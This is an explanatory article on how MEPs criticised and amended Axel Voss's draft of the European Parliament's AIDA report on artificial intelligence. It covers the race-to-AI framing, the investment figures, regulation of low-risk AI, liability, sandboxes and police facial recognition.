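# Criticism of the European Parliament's AIDA report on artificial intelligence

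## What was the AIDA report, and who objected to it?

The AIDA report is a resolution on artificial intelligence (AI) that the European Parliament adopted on 3 May 2022. It is named after the committee that prepared it, the Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament (MEP), presented a first draft on 9 November 2021. Other MEPs objected that Voss had described AI as a race Europe was losing, had put too much trust in technology and too little in regulation, and wanted to weaken the EU's data protection law. MEPs from across the political spectrum, including Voss, tabled 1,384 amendments. Negotiators rewrote much of the text over the winter, and most of the groups that had wanted changes then voted for it.

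### The committee and its mandate

Parliament set up the AIDA committee in June 2020 by 574 votes to 41, with 72 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Decision on setting up a special committee on artificial intelligence* (2020) set the committee's size at 33 members and its term at 12 months. The committee began work in September 2020 and ran until 23 March 2022 after its term was extended.

MEPs asked the committee to analyse the effect of AI on the EU economy, in fields from skills and health to defence and energy. It also had to study the challenges of deploying AI, AI's contribution to business value and growth, and the strategies of non-EU countries. At the end of its work, it had to submit medium- and long-term objectives to Parliament's permanent committees, with the main steps towards them.

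The mandate is relevant to the complaint that Voss wrote too much about competition. Parliament had asked for much of that material. The mandate covers economic growth and other countries' strategies, and Parliament's summary of it does not list fundamental rights as a subject. But Parliament also told the committee to start from several papers by the European Commission, the EU's executive, including a white paper on "excellence and trust" and a report on safety and liability. A drafter could therefore have emphasized either competition or trust and safety while staying within the mandate.

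Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, chaired the committee, which meant running its meetings and votes. Voss was the rapporteur, the member who writes the draft and negotiates the final wording. The November text was therefore Voss's proposal, and the committee had not yet voted on it.

MEPs sit in political groups organised by party family, not nationality. Voss belongs to the centre-right European People's Party (EPP). The Socialists and Democrats (S&D) are centre-left, Renew Europe is liberal, and the Greens/EFA and The Left sit further left. The European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) and the nationalist Identity and Democracy group (ID) were to the right of the EPP. A group can name a "shadow rapporteur" to follow a report and negotiate for the group. Renew's was Andrus Ansip of Estonia, according to Renew Europe (2022).

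### What the report could and could not do

Normally only the Commission can propose an EU law. In an own-initiative report, Parliament can state a political position without waiting for a proposal and urge the Commission or national governments to act, but it cannot compel them. The vote's only formal consequence was that Parliament's president had to forward the text to the Council, where the governments sit, and to the Commission. Parliament gives that instruction in the last of the 165 paragraphs of the official draft, Voss's *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2021).

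The argument nonetheless involved two laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which dates from 2016, governs the use of personal data in the EU. An organisation needs a legal ground, such as consent, to use personal data, and must generally use the data only for the purpose for which it collected them. These rules restrict developers of machine-learning systems, who want large amounts of data, often for purposes nobody foresaw when the data were collected.

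The AI Act was then only a proposal, which the Commission had published on 21 April 2021. It became law in 2024. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, and requires only transparency, or nothing, for most of the rest.

The AIDA report was not binding and could not change either law, but it could put Parliament on record, in a text negotiators could quote, just as the AI Act negotiations were starting. The same people were also involved in both. Tudorache and Brando Benifei, an Italian S&D member of AIDA, were Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act. Bertuzzi (2022), in *EU lawmakers adopt recommendations on Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that a colleague had accused Voss of trying to link the two files. Several parliamentary officials told Bertuzzi that the connection should not be exaggerated, since much tougher negotiations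 lay ahead on the law itself.

### Why there are two drafts

The draft report exists in two versions, so a reader checking a criticism of it needs to know which one the criticism refers to. The official version, dated 2 November 2021, is 37 pages long. In a note at the end, Voss explained that the complete "EU Roadmap for AI" had exceeded the character limit for such reports, so many of the policy recommendations in Chapter 4 were missing. Voss promised to table all the dropped paragraphs as amendments on 6 December, and directed readers to a personal website for the complete version, with the missing passages highlighted in yellow.

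That complete version, also titled *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2021), is 55 pages long and dated 9 November. Both versions have the same reference number, PE680.928v01-00, so readers can tell which one is cited from the page count but not from the number alone.

The choice of version doesn't affect some criticisms. The introduction, which warns that Europe could become a "digital colony", is the same in both. But the choice matters a great deal for the data protection dispute, because Voss's main proposals on the GDPR were among the recommendations cut to meet the limit. A reader who opens only the official draft may conclude that the critics invented those proposals.

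### The 1,384 amendments

MEPs had until noon on 16 December 2021 to table amendments. The European Parliament published them in five batches dated 21 December, numbered in the order of the paragraphs they would change. The batches include *Amendements 1* (2021) and *Amendements 556* (2021) in French, *Amendments 826* (2021) in English, and the last batch, *Ändringsförslag 1109* (2021), in Swedish, which ends at number 1384. The total averages more than eight amendments per paragraph of the official draft.

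| Document | Amendments | Part of the official draft |
|---|---|---|
| PE703.073 | 1–281 | from the opening list of legal references |
| PE703.074 | 282–555 | as far as paragraph 63 |
| PE703.075 | 556–825 | from paragraph 63 |
| PE703.076 | 826–1108 | from paragraph 104 |
| PE703.077 | 1109–1384 | from paragraph 140 |

Each entry names the MEPs behind it, and the group if they acted for one. Two columns below the names show Voss's wording on the left and the proposed wording on the right. To find out who objected to a passage, a reader can look up its paragraph number in the official draft, find the batch that covers that paragraph, and compare the columns.

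In paragraph 140, Voss asked the Commission to help move knowledge from AI research into business, partly through "regulatory sandboxes", schemes in which companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. The Left asked to delete the paragraph (Amendment 1109) and also offered a replacement (1111), warning that companies in a sandbox would escape some data protection duties and that the industry lobby was using sandboxes to bring in high-risk AI. Some S&D members kept Voss's text and added citizens' panels (1110), while others added a line on close ties between universities and industry (1112). Eight Renew members, including Ansip and Tudorache, went further than Voss and asked for sandboxes where companies could experiment in an unregulated space (1113).

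The number of amendments is a poor measure of hostility to the draft. Some oppose it, some take its positions further, and some come from Voss. On paragraph 142, about a European "lighthouse" centre for AI research, Voss and 15 EPP colleagues proposed concentrating the money in a single region and expressly ruled out a distributed network (1119). Henna Virkkunen, one of the 15, then separately proposed a distributed centre (1121), in nearly the same words as six S&D members (1124). The Greens proposed deleting the whole paragraph (1118).

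Readers can also trace the recommendations cut because of the character limit by looking for entries with Voss's name. Only a line-by-line comparison with the full draft can show whether all of them were restored.

The lists give no reasons for the entries on paragraphs 140 and 142, so a reader has to infer the objection from the new wording. This is easy with The Left's warning about sandboxes and harder with an amendment that only deletes text. The lists also don't show whose objections prevailed. Negotiators from the groups wrote compromise amendments. The committee adopted all of them on 22 March 2022, and the individual amendments they covered then lapsed, according to the European Parliament's minutes of the meeting, *Procès-verbal de la réunion du mardi 22 mars 2022* (2022).

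### From the first presentation to the final vote

Voss presented the draft on 9 November, calling the EU "miles behind the US and China" and most AI applications risk-free, according to the European Parliament's press release *Artificial intelligence*. Research Professional News' *German politician describes most artificial intelligence systems now in use* used the second point as its headline.

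The committee debated the amendments on 13 January 2022. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Damian Boeselager insists on need to fight against discrimination* reported that the political groups disagreed over how the future AI law should fit with the GDPR. Boeselager, a German MEP, sat with the Greens.

By the next debate, on 10 February, negotiators had finished only the first chapter and parts of the second, with under six weeks to go. Mangin's *Artificial intelligence, last sticking points of Axel Voss' report* quoted Voss listing the issues that still divided them: data protection, whether to mention China by name, geopolitics, the GDPR, and data that AI systems generate. Voss said the liberals had "made an effort". Benifei welcomed the improvements to the opening section but thought a lot of work remained on issues that mattered to the S&D. Ansip wanted the report to leave law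 enforcement to Parliament's later work.

The committee voted on 22 March. Parliament's minutes include a roll call, so the split by group is certain:

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| S&D | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Renew | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Greens/EFA | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-attached | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The Left | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| ECR | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| ID | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 25 | 2 | 6 |

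No group split its vote. The S&D, the Greens and Renew all backed the final report after trying to change many parts of the draft Voss had presented in November. Their votes endorsed the rewritten text and should not be read as approval of that draft. Ansip called the final report "a good vision paper" in a statement reposted by IEU Monitoring.

The two votes against came from Pernando Barrena Arza and Sandra Pereira of The Left. In February Barrena had said that "all the safeguards for the preservation of democracy" were not yet in place, and that The Left wanted AI "based on higher standards". By contrast, Geert Bourgeois, one of the ECR's three abstainers, had warned in the same debate against over-regulating companies, especially small ones. Both remarks came more than a month before the vote, and they suggest motives but are not explanations of vote. Mangin reported no comparable remark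 from an ID member.

The full Parliament then adopted the resolution on 3 May by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*. These totals do not show how each group voted. In committee, critics on the left voted against and those on the right abstained, and the full Parliament may have split the same way, though this is a guess.

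### Who the critics were

The critics on record are mostly other MEPs. Bertuzzi described the early dispute as one between "progressive political groups" and a conservative rapporteur, over a narrative "too focused on international competition". That fairly describes the main dispute, but it leaves out liberals who found Voss too cautious on regulatory sandboxes and conservatives who feared too many rules.

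The sources differ in how precisely they record each objection. Amendments are signed, dated and exact, but they don't give reasons. Press reports do, but only in a sentence or two and sometimes in translation. Mangin wrote in French, so the English quotations from the February debate may not be the speakers' own words.

Outside Parliament, rights groups, consumer organisations, trade unions and academics said a lot about AI in these years. Much of it resembles what MEPs said about Voss's draft, but that does not make it criticism of the report. For example, Bertuzzi's article on the committee vote quotes Laure Baudrihaye-Gerard of the organisation Fair Trials, who said that AI replicates "all forms of discrimination, racism, and bias", and Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, on the danger of building systems for biometric identification in public places. Both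 were speaking at a Euractiv event on the risks of AI a week earlier, and neither quotation mentions the AIDA report.

A statement by the digital rights organisations EDRi, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, or by the consumer federation BEUC, likewise counts as criticism of this report only if it addresses the report or one of its drafts. Only MEPs can table amendments, so these organisations' absence from the amendment lists is not evidence of their views.

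AIDA held hearings with experts, policy-makers and business representatives, and summarised them in working papers that also set out the political groups' positions, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2022). Voss listed six of these papers at the head of the official draft, on health, the Green Deal, external policy, competitiveness, democracy and the labour market. The latest is from June 2021, five months before the draft came out, so witnesses at those hearings may have disagreed with ideas that Voss later adopted, but they could not have been objecting to the draft itself.

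## Did the draft wrongly describe AI as a race that Europe was losing?

Voss had good evidence that the EU trailed the United States in AI, and weaker evidence that it trailed China in almost everything. The draft's figures do not support his claim that the EU was fighting for its survival. The critics in Parliament mostly objected to that kind of language. Few of them denied that Europe was behind, and several kept the word "race" in their own amendments.

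### The argument in the draft

In paragraph 2, Voss wrote that the digital revolution had set off "a global tech race" which could move power away from the West. He said Europe had led in technology for centuries but had fallen behind in a "winner-takes-most" economy (paragraph 3). He also wrote that authoritarian states were using digital tools against democracies (paragraph 4) and that foreign companies were taking Europe's best ideas, talent and firms (paragraph 5). Voss concluded in paragraph 6 that the race had become "a fight for survival for the EU", and that the EU would end up "a digital colony of China, the US and other states" unless it acted quickly. In paragraph 8, he described a race for leadership in AI within the wider tech race.

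Voss also wrote in paragraph 8 that AI has no "magical powers" and that the reality is "much less dramatic" than talk of machines taking over. So the alarm in these paragraphs is almost entirely about who controls the technology.

In paragraphs 79 to 101, Voss compared the EU with the US and China on regulation, market position and investment. He concluded that the EU was behind both "in virtually every category" except regulation, and was "currently on the losing side". He repeated the warning in paragraph 155 and wrote of "an existential threat to our democracy and prosperity".

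Bertuzzi summed up the critics' complaint as a narrative in which the EU was "inevitably falling behind", which is a little stronger than what Voss wrote. Paragraph 101 leaves the EU "a small window of opportunity", and the whole roadmap depends on the EU still being able to catch up.

### Where the figures came from

Voss took the main investment figures from a March 2020 paper by Deutsche Bank's research arm. Asgard, a venture capital investor, produced the start-up shares in 2018, and the list of 100 leading AI companies came from Analytics Insight, a technology news site. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, counted the companies using AI. Voss cited *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, a study by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, for the claim that European research was losing influence and researchers were leaving.

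| Measure in the draft | US | China | EU | Source Voss gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI, 2018 | EUR 31 billion | EUR 21 billion | EUR 3.4 billion | Deutsche Bank |
| Public investment in AI per year | EUR 5.1 billion | up to EUR 6.8 billion | EUR 1 billion | Deutsche Bank |
| Research spending by software and computer services firms, 2019 | EUR 100 billion | EUR 20 billion | EUR 12.5 billion | none |
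| Share of AI start-ups | 40% | 11% | 22% | Asgard |
| Companies among the 100 leading in AI | "vast majority" | 3 | 4 | Analytics Insight |
| Takeovers of AI companies, 2020 | 130 | 3 | 30 | none |
| Companies using AI | no figure | no figure | 7% | Eurostat |

The EU is far behind the US in every row that allows a comparison. China spent much more than the EU, but the EU had twice China's share of start-ups, ten times as many takeovers and one more company in the top 100, which does not fit "virtually every category". However, the UK was still a member in 2018, so if Asgard counted British start-ups as European, its figure overstates the share of the post-Brexit EU that Voss was writing about.

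The 7% adoption rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because Voss wrote that the EU "lags behind" in using AI but gave no American or Chinese rate for comparison. Voss also applied the figure to "all EU companies", while the European Parliament's final report limited it to companies with at least ten employees, in 2020.

The negotiators also replaced some of the investment figures. Voss's draft put venture capital and private equity funding at EUR 12.3 billion in the US and EUR 1.2 billion in the EU, a ratio of about ten to one. The adopted text gives EUR 12.6 billion and EUR 2.8 billion for 2019, which still puts the US well ahead, at four and a half to one.

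In paragraph 7, Voss wrote that AI would add more than "EUR 11 billion" to the world economy by 2030, almost matching China's GDP in 2020. This was clearly an error, since China's GDP that year was about EUR 13 trillion and the comparison only works if he meant trillion. Jörgen Warborn, a Swedish EPP member, corrected the figure in Amendment 98, and Voss and other EPP members did so in Amendment 99. Five other amendments reworded the paragraph but repeated the mistake. The corrected figure was also uncertain, as S&D members proposed EUR 2.2 trillion (Amendment 92) and The Left proposed EUR 15.7 trillion (Amendment 97). Negotiators settled on EUR 11 trillion, gave no source, and dropped the comparison with China.

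According to the European Parliament's more recent *MEPs’ proposals to boost European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure*, the EU relies on non-EU countries for more than 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. Rolland-Calligaro (2026), in *What a vote on technological sovereignty tells us about today’s Europe*, gave nearly the same figure when the full Parliament voted on that report in January 2026, so both figures probably come from one estimate. The estimate supports Voss's worry about relying on others, but it covers digital technology as a whole, so it can't show how far behind the EU is in AI.

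### What other MEPs wanted to change

The S&D responded mainly by proposing to delete paragraphs. In the European Parliament's amendment lists, Benifei and S&D colleagues asked to remove paragraphs 2, 3 and 4 entirely (Amendments 43, 51 and 61), along with 5 and 6. Most of the same members kept the phrase "global tech race" in their rewrite of paragraph 8 (Amendment 113), so the deletions don't show that they rejected the whole idea of a race.

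The Left also kept the idea of a race in paragraph 2 but changed its purpose from great-power status to the EU's ability to make its own decisions (45). Its amendment credited the GDPR with opening the way for trustworthy systems built on high standards, which presented the law as a success the EU already had in global competition. The Left also removed the reference to authoritarian states from paragraph 4 (63), leaving digital manipulation as a threat with no named source. Some S&D members kept that reference and added companies (64).

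The Greens offered the most developed alternative, co-signed by Benifei and Miapetra Kumpula-Natri of the S&D. They accepted that AI had a geopolitical dimension (amendment 47) and that Europe invested much less than the US or China, but said that it remained competitive in AI research (55). In amendment 56, they questioned whether countries should be treated as the competitors. They argued that most technology companies have customers, shareholders, employees and suppliers in many countries, and that the harm done by an oligopoly, a market controlled by a few firms, depends on the structure of the market and not on where the firms are based.

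This objection is stronger than a complaint about tone. If it is right, a European giant with the same market power would harm European customers as much as an American one, so "winning" would not help them. But the location of a company's headquarters still matters in another way, because a foreign government can put pressure on companies under its jurisdiction.

Renew's edits were mild. Its members wrote that "many" regard digital sovereignty as a condition of great-power status (46), replaced sovereignty with competitiveness (48), and removed the warning about falling living standards (54). Voss and EPP colleagues kept the description of AI as a race and added sabotage to the list of threats (65). They also changed "European values" to universal values that the EU defends (53).

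Voss had defended the urgency from the start. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence development, draft ‘Voss’ report presented to European Parliament* quoted him warning that without action now, "EU values will be marginalised" and European companies sidelined. In an interview in EU Reporter's *AI*, he said that "speed is a question of competition in this area" and that Europe could offer the world standards based on fundamental rights.

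### Race narratives and the fight over standards

Academics had been criticising this way of talking about AI for some years. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of describing AI as a race from those of an actual race. They argued that a race, or even the belief in one, can encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance and raise the risk of conflict. They suggested describing AI in ways that make cooperation easier.

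Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar, took a different view in *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'* (2021), arguing that countries competing to develop AI also end up competing to regulate it. Smuha argued that good rules can help a country compete to develop AI by giving companies legal certainty and encouraging people to use the technology. ÓhÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which challenges the story of a race between the US and China towards superintelligence.

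None of these works criticizes the AIDA report, since the first two came out before Voss's draft and the third is about the US and China, but they are still useful for testing it. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's worry fits paragraph 154, where Voss wanted to exempt purely military and national security uses of AI from civilian AI law. The Commission's proposed AI Act already left out purely military systems, but Voss justified his exemption by saying that too much regulation could put the EU "at a disadvantage to its adversaries", which is the reasoning Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh feared. The adopted text instead demands strict human control over any military use of AI.

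Voss's side could defend the draft without talk of survival by arguing that a region that falls behind loses its say over the rules. Renew Europe made this argument after the committee vote, warning that if the EU failed to set standards for AI, "they will be decided elsewhere". Bourgeois of the ECR made a similar point in Amendment 104, so the argument had support beyond the EPP.

The answer is more convincing for technical standards than for laws. The Left's example of the GDPR weakens it for laws, because the EU wrote an influential law without having many of the world's big data companies. Voss partly conceded this in paragraph 86, on the "Brussels effect", in which the EU's market and regulatory power gives its rules influence abroad. Engineers, many of them from companies, write technical standards in specialised bodies, so a region with few strong AI companies will probably have fewer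 people taking part. Voss noted in paragraph 83 that China had plans to engage in those bodies, but he gave no figures on who writes the standards.

### Paragraph 2, from draft to final text

The Greens' Amendment 47 shows how much the critics could change. The middle column paraphrases the French version.

| Draft | Amendment 47 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| The digital revolution has triggered "a global tech race" | AI development has a geopolitical dimension | The digital revolution has triggered "a global competition" |
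| No cause beyond the digital revolution | It comes from the economic value and technological capabilities gathered in the economies that spend most on researching, developing and marketing AI | The same explanation, in almost the same words |
| Digital sovereignty is "a prerequisite for great-power status" | Digital sovereignty has become a political goal in many countries | "Digital competitiveness and open strategic autonomy" have become a central goal in several countries |
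| Power could shift "away from the Western world" | Deleted | New technologies could affect "the geopolitical power status of entire countries" |

The middle of the new paragraph comes from the amendment by the Greens and their two S&D co-signatories. The opening is still Voss's, with "competition" in place of "race". "Competitiveness" matches Renew's Amendment 48, and "strategic autonomy" appears in The Left's Amendment 45. The last clause keeps Voss's concern about power but no longer sets the West against everyone else. Benifei had signed both the Greens' amendment and the S&D's request to delete the paragraph, so the request was probably an opening position.

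Other parts of the Greens' case went into the report. Paragraph 3 of the text the European Parliament adopted describes Europe as "relatively competitive" in AI research. Paragraph 98 repeats the point that technology companies don't fit neatly within national borders, but leaves out the sentence saying that the harm from oligopolies doesn't depend on where the companies are based.

### What happened to "digital colony"

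Eight amendments dealt with paragraph 6, and seven of them would have removed the phrase "digital colony". The S&D and the Greens proposed deleting the whole paragraph (78 and 79). The Left wrote instead about limiting dependence on other countries (80), and two of its members wrote about strategic autonomy (83). Renew members submitted two versions without the phrase (81 and 82). Even Voss and 14 EPP colleagues dropped it, writing that the EU would be at the mercy of China, the US and others (84). Only the Italian MEP Sabrina Pignedoli kept the phrase, but she softened "fight for survival" to "priority" (85).

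The final paragraph 6 combines several of these. In it, the competition for technological leadership "has become a priority in the EU", as in Pignedoli's version. If the EU fails to act, it will end up "having to follow rules and standards set by others", which is close to Renew's 82. The text no longer mentions China, the US, a colony or a fight for survival. Bertuzzi therefore correctly reported that the warning had gone, but described it as a warning about China alone.

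The Brussels Times' *The EU is losing the AI race, says report adopted by MEPs*, which covered the vote in the full Parliament, still told readers that the report warned of becoming a "digital colony". Its sentence closely follows one in EU Reporter's article about the November draft, and both articles quote Voss's call to "concentrate, prioritise, invest". The newspaper most likely used material about the draft, so its article is not evidence that the phrase survived.

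Voss may have added to the confusion. Science|Business' *Parliament gives EU a push to move faster on artificial intelligence* (2022) quoted him telling the final debate that Europe risked "the status of digital colonies subjugated to other regions". Parliament did not vote on the speech. The phrase has since spread beyond the EPP. In January 2026 Rolland-Calligaro quoted Michał Kobosko, a Polish member of Renew, warning that without action "we run the risk of becoming a digital colony", although Renew members had tried to remove those words four years earlier.

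### The competitive language that survived

The negotiators softened the draft's account of what was at stake more than its judgment that the EU was behind. The draft described the EU as behind "in virtually every category", which they changed to "in many categories". They also replaced "on the losing side" with "still far from fulfilling its aspiration" to compete globally. In the conclusion, they changed the "existential threat" to "a challenge to political stability and economic competitiveness".

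The European Parliament still said that Europe had "fallen behind", that there was "fierce global AI competition" and "a global contest for AI leadership", and that only eight of the top 200 digital companies were based in the EU. The roadmap's title still included the phrase "becoming a global leader". Voss also kept the claim that "to be a global power means to be a leader in AI" in his explanatory statement at the end. Rapporteurs write these statements themselves and MEPs don't vote on them, so that claim is Voss's view and not Parliament's.

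Parliament returned to the word "race" right after the vote. In its press release of 3 May, reposted by IEU Monitoring (2022), it announced that the EU had fallen behind in "the global race for tech leadership", whereas the text MEPs had adopted uses "competition".

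## Did the draft trust technology too much and regulation too little?

Voss planned to catch up by using AI much more widely, with very little regulation for most systems and fairly strict rules for the riskiest. Critics attacked both parts of this plan. They accused him of techno-solutionism, the belief that technology can solve most social problems. That charge fits his general claims for AI better than his case studies, which list many dangers. His weakest proposal was to exempt AI that companies sell to each other. This could have left many people unprotected, and negotiators removed it.

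### AI as a solution to social problems

In paragraph 14, Voss wrote, without giving a source, that the vast majority of AI systems in use were "almost or even completely risk-free". His examples were automatic translation, gaming machines, factory robots and "Eureka machines", a term he did not explain. He may well be right about most systems, but the number of low-risk systems is a poor measure of harm, since one faulty system for detecting welfare fraud can do more damage than many translation tools.

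Voss concluded in paragraph 15 that public debate should be "more focused on the enormous potential of AI", which he said could help with problems such as climate change, pandemics and starvation. In paragraph 78 he added that AI usually supplied "very effective counter measures" against its own risks, but his case studies don't support this. He conceded in paragraph 67 that nobody had yet managed to use AI effectively against fake news. In paragraph 44 he warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgment, a problem that more AI would not obviously fix. This kind of overuse has been cited as a major factor in several aircraft crashes.

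The climate figures came from Parliament's papers. One study estimated that AI could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by up to 4% by 2030, and an AIDA working paper put the savings from digital technology at ten times its footprint. Voss wrote that AI systems should use less energy, but gave no figure for their consumption. In the adopted text, Parliament kept the 4% estimate and attributed the tenfold saving to "some estimates". It added that data traffic and digital infrastructure used about 7% of the world's electricity, a share that could rise to 13% by 2030. All these figures except the 4% cover digital technology in general, so they can't show whether AI saves more energy than it uses.

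On health, Voss wrote that AI could save "millions of lives", again without a source. He had better support for his claim that AI already outperformed doctors in some diagnoses, linking to a *Nature* paper on breast cancer. But a result for one kind of diagnosis does not justify the hope in paragraph 23 that health apps would reduce the need to consult a professional. Negotiators dropped that hope and wrote that AI must play a supporting role under human oversight. They also asked for something like clinical trials for medical AI, and cited research on the pitfalls of using machine learning to detect COVID-19 from chest scans.

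In his draft, Voss warned about AI in missile launch facilities, surveillance at work and citizen scoring, and wrote that no algorithm is completely impartial. But in paragraph 156 he wanted the benefits of AI to guide regulation and public communication, and left out the risks. In the adopted text, "both these benefits and risks" should guide regulation and communication. Negotiators also replaced the claim that "the vast majority" of AI systems are nearly risk-free with one that "the majority" are low-risk, and wrote that the full extent of AI's risks was uncertain.

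Some of the new caution came from the Greens, Benifei and Kumpula-Natri. In the European Parliament's first batch of amendments, they proposed saying that digital technologies should serve humanity (Amendment 40) and that AI could reduce human agency (Amendment 42). Both points are in the adopted text. Parliament nevertheless told journalists, in a press release reposted by IEU Monitoring, that debate should focus on AI's "enormous potential to complement human labour", which is close to paragraph 15 of Voss's draft.

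### Which uses needed a law

In paragraph 108, Voss wrote that only high-risk uses needed legal safeguards and that businesses should regulate low-risk ones themselves. The S&D, the Greens and The Left each asked to delete the paragraph (Amendments 858 to 860). Five of the S&D members who wanted it deleted also offered a compromise (Amendment 861), in which public authorities would monitor and, if necessary, audit the companies' self-regulation. The S&D also pointed out in Amendment 863 that "low-risk" did not mean "risk-free".

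The dispute was smaller than it looks, because the Commission's proposed AI Act also put few or no duties on most low-risk systems. Voss supported one of the Act's main transparency rules, writing in paragraph 115 that it was "very useful" to make some AI systems identify themselves to the people using them. The harder question was who decides whether a system is low-risk, because a company that wrongly judges its own system to be low-risk avoids the safeguards.

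In paragraph 110, Voss went further and argued that companies could settle liability and other legal problems by contract, and that small firms and start-ups would benefit from a "B2B exclusion", an exemption for business-to-business uses. But AI often affects people who are not party to the contract. If an employer buys a program to rank job applicants, the sale is between two businesses, but a biased program harms the applicants. The Commission had listed recruitment as high-risk for that reason, and Voss did not say whether the exclusion would exempt such systems.

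The S&D and The Left wanted to delete paragraph 110 as well (874 and 875). The Greens objected that small companies may need legal protection against dominant suppliers (876). Four Renew members kept the exclusion but added that small firms often have a weaker negotiating position (877), which is a better argument against leaving them to rely on contracts than for it.

Voss also proposed three categories of ethical principles. The first, which included human dignity, would be mandatory. Most companies would only be "encouraged" to follow the other two, on good practice and sustainability, through non-binding "soft law" (paragraph 113). The Left wanted binding requirements instead (884). Opposition to Voss's approach also came from outside the left. Bourgeois of the ECR cut the sentence on soft law (893), and members of ID and Renew separately removed a clause against ethical guidelines stricter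 than existing rules (881 and 882).

### Transparency, checks and liability

Voss wrote in paragraph 115 that developers could not always explain how their systems worked, and that transparency had to be balanced against trade secrets. The technical point was reasonable, since machine-learning systems can be hard to interpret even for their makers. Trade secrets are a different kind of reason, because a company may be able to explain a decision but prefer not to. The Greens kept the technical point and cut the reference to trade secrets (904).

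In paragraph 117, Voss supported requiring companies to assess the risks of their own systems before selling them. He warned that heavier "conformity assessments", checks that a product meets the legal requirements, could make AI businesses unviable. The S&D suggested third-party checks for high-risk uses (863). Voss was again closer to the Commission than his critics were, because the proposed AI Act let most providers of high-risk systems do their own checks.

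Other parts of the draft were stricter. Developers of high-risk AI would have to keep secure logs of what their systems did and build in "kill switches" so that a person could stop the system at once (paragraph 118). Operators of high-risk systems would have to carry insurance and would face strict liability, meaning that they would pay for harm even if they were not at fault (paragraph 121). If a low-risk system caused harm, the law would presume that the operator was at fault. Voss and EPP colleagues later proposed treating "general AI systems" as high-risk by default (870), which is hard to square with seeing Voss simply as a deregulator. The adopted text did not include that proposal.

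| Subject, with draft and adopted paragraphs | Adopted text | Closest source |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk AI (108, now 133) | Many uses may need transparency; no mention of self-regulation | S&D 861 and 863, Renew 862 |
| Business-to-business AI (110, now 136) | Smaller firms may need legal protection; no exclusion | Greens 876 |
| Ethics (111–113, now 137) | Mandatory principles include fundamental rights; no mention of soft law | Greens 879 |
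| Biased data (114, now 138) | Error-free data is nearly impossible, but the EU should consider mandatory human rights checks | EPP 897, Renew 899 |
| Transparency (115, now 139) | Duties help "in many cases" but are not always feasible; the law must protect trade secrets from espionage | Greens 904, Renew 906 |
| Checks before sale (117, now 141) | Self-assessment plus third-party checks "could be useful" | Voss's draft, S&D 863 |
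| Logs and off switches (118, now 142) | Kept, with "stop buttons" for "kill switches" | Voss's draft |
| Liability (121, now 146) | Strict liability and insurance kept for high-risk AI | Voss's draft |

Some of the compromises were inconsistent with each other. Paragraph 139 accepts that explainability is not always possible, but paragraph 142 says people should "always" be able to understand a system's output and reasoning.

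### A board or an agency

MEPs disagreed over who should supervise AI. In paragraph 104 of the draft, Voss preferred a European AI Board, made up of national authorities and EU bodies, to a "costly new EU Agency". Some S&D members wanted the agency (amendments 826 and 836), arguing that it would be cost-effective, prevent fragmentation and bring together the necessary expertise. Another S&D amendment (835) described an agency with much more power than a coordinating board, able to investigate suspected rights violations and approve or reject sensitive uses.

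But the S&D had no single position. Another amendment from its members asked for a board (amendment 833), and another for just a "body" (832). Kumpula-Natri, Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques and Sven Mikser signed all five S&D amendments. The Left kept Voss's preference for a board (834), while the Greens asked only for a well-funded mechanism (827). Six Renew members "strongly" preferred a board and wanted private companies on it (830). Voss and EPP colleagues proposed admitting business, research and civil society groups without voting rights (829).

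Negotiators avoided choosing between an agency and a board. Paragraph 127 of the adopted text calls for consistent enforcement across the EU and mentions neither. The AI Act later created a board, along with an AI Office inside the Commission.

### The Greens and regulatory sandboxes

The Greens also backed regulatory sandboxes. Their Amendment 838 would have let developers experiment under supervision "outside the strict application of regulatory rules". Amendment 839, from Voss and the EPP, shares that phrase and much of the other wording, so the two texts probably have a common origin.

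Voss also wanted sandboxes to "detect regulatory obstacles to innovation", and suggested that new business models might protect users better than the original rules did. The Greens' narrower version left out both ideas but kept the aim of challenging existing legislation. The adopted paragraph 129 is more cautious than either amendment. It supports supervised tests in a controlled environment and does not mention relaxing or challenging the rules.

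### Facial recognition by the police

The draft conflicted most clearly with Parliament's existing position on policing. On 6 October 2021, MEPs had voted by 377 to 248, with 62 abstentions, for a resolution that opposed biometric mass surveillance and called for a ban on automated recognition of people's features in publicly accessible places. Less than a month later, Voss listed the resolution among the draft's references but took a different position.

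In paragraph 61, Voss criticised policymakers who called for outright bans without analysing whether they were necessary. In paragraph 62, he described biometric AI as potentially "highly appropriate and beneficial", for uses ranging from identifying trafficking victims to penalising illegal parking. In paragraph 151, he supported "real-time facial recognition in select locations" against serious crime and suggested that well-made algorithms might be more neutral than human officers. That suggestion is in tension with paragraph 69, where he wrote that algorithms learn to be as discriminatory as the society they observe.

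The case for limited police use is strongest for finding a kidnapped child or preventing an attack, where a delay could lead to deaths. Opponents reply that the cameras have to scan everyone who passes to find one person, so even a narrow purpose requires wide surveillance. Voss's limit on locations does not resolve this objection, and parking offences are a poor reason to accept such surveillance.

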